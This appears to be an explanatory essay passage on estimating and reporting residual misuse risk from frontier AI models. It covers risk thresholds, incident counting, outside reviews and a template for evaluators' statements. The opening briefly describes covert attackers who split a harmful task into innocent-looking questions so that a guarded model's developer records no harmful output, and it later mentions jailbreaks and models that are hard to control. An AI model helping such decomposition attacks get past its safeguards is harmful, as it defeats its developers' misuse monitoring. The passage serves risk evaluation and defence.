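An attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking questions leaves little for a developer to detect. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures the uplift from a strong, guarded model as the extra share of malicious tasks that the attacker completes compared with using a weak, unguarded model alone. The strong model could provide all of that uplift without its developer recording any harmful output.

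Incident databases, which collect public reports of harm, may record that a fraud or cyberattack happened without showing whether a model helped. Victims may not know whether one was used, and journalists are more likely to cover unusual cases than routine ones.

Comparing two lists of misuse cases gives a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases, the police find 30, and six appear on both lists. The developer found six of the police's 30 cases, so if the searches were independent, it found about a fifth of all cases, and the total is around 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. The true total is probably higher, because careless offenders are more likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither.

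### Numbers, thresholds or no release

Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain risk model is generally more useful than none, although they advise caution when the result depends heavily on the model's details. Numbers are most useful when they expose a disagreement. For example, two assessors who both call a risk "low" may discover that one expects ten attempts a year and the other 10,000.

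Informal judgements can also lead to disorder when a decision is urgent. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how government officials improvised when they feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

A figure such as 0.45 events a year could be mistaken for a measurement, though most of its inputs are guesses. Qualitative thresholds avoid some of these guesses, such as how many people want to make a weapon.

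But a qualitative threshold can be too vague to test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 review of a later system card, thezvi complains that Anthropic's threshold decisions come down to "vibes". In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report from these exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but asks what result would have crossed that threshold. Thresholds can also change between assessments, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated one for novel weapons.

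Outside reviewers can at least partly test a verbal risk rating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim in February that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the company had not adequately supported the claim. The review did not cover misuse by customers, but it shows that a risk claim made without numbers can still lack adequate support.

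Others would rather not release some models at all. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays an Axios investigation, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think some unreleased models may never reach the public. They worry mainly that the models are hard to control, but the same reasoning applies to misuse when the possible harm is irreversible and the estimates span a factor of 100. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases. Withholding a model also deprives people of its benefits, and Anthropic points out that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk.

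A range is more useful than a single estimate for deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a regulator will accept at most five added events a year in the first example. Every result in the table of inputs is below five, but the combined worst case is 58. A well-supported range favours release if it lies entirely below the limit and refusal if it lies entirely above it. If the limit falls inside the range, the decision depends on how much weight the regulator gives to the worst cases, and the regulator should say so openly.

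### What an evaluator's statement should contain

A reader can use an estimate only if its conditions are clear. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts, developers should disclose what their chemical and biological tests cover, how they ran them and how the results affected decisions. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a working group that separates what an evaluation examined from what its findings can establish. For instance, a test of a model without safeguards is evidence about capability but not about safeguards.

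The table sets out the contents of a statement about residual harm, with invented entries.

| Item | What the evaluator should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rules that define a harmful output, with their date | Company malware policy of 1 March |
| Threat model | Who might cause the harm, their skills and access, and how often they try | Novices with ordinary accounts, about 1,000 attempts a year |
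| Baseline | The tools people would otherwise use | Web search and open-weight models available in January |
| Tested configuration | Model version, settings, guardrails and access tier | Public version with reasoning on and all classifiers running |
| Attempts | Number of requests, hours spent and whether testers could adapt | 10,000 requests over 2,000 hours, with adaptation allowed |
| Judge error | How often the judge misses harmful outputs and wrongly flags harmless ones | Misses 10% and wrongly flags 1%, from a human check of 1,000 outputs |
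| Interval | A range for residual harm, with severe outcomes listed separately | 0.1 to 8 added events a year, and a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a catastrophe |
| Expiry date | When the estimate lapses, and what would end it sooner | Six months, or on any change to the model or its safeguards |

The interval should include uncertainty about attempts and uplift as well as sampling error. A test with 10,000 requests may measure the judge's verdicts precisely, but the number of attackers may still be almost unknown.

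The expiry date needs an owner, someone with the authority to withdraw the statement early if, for example, a universal jailbreak becomes public.
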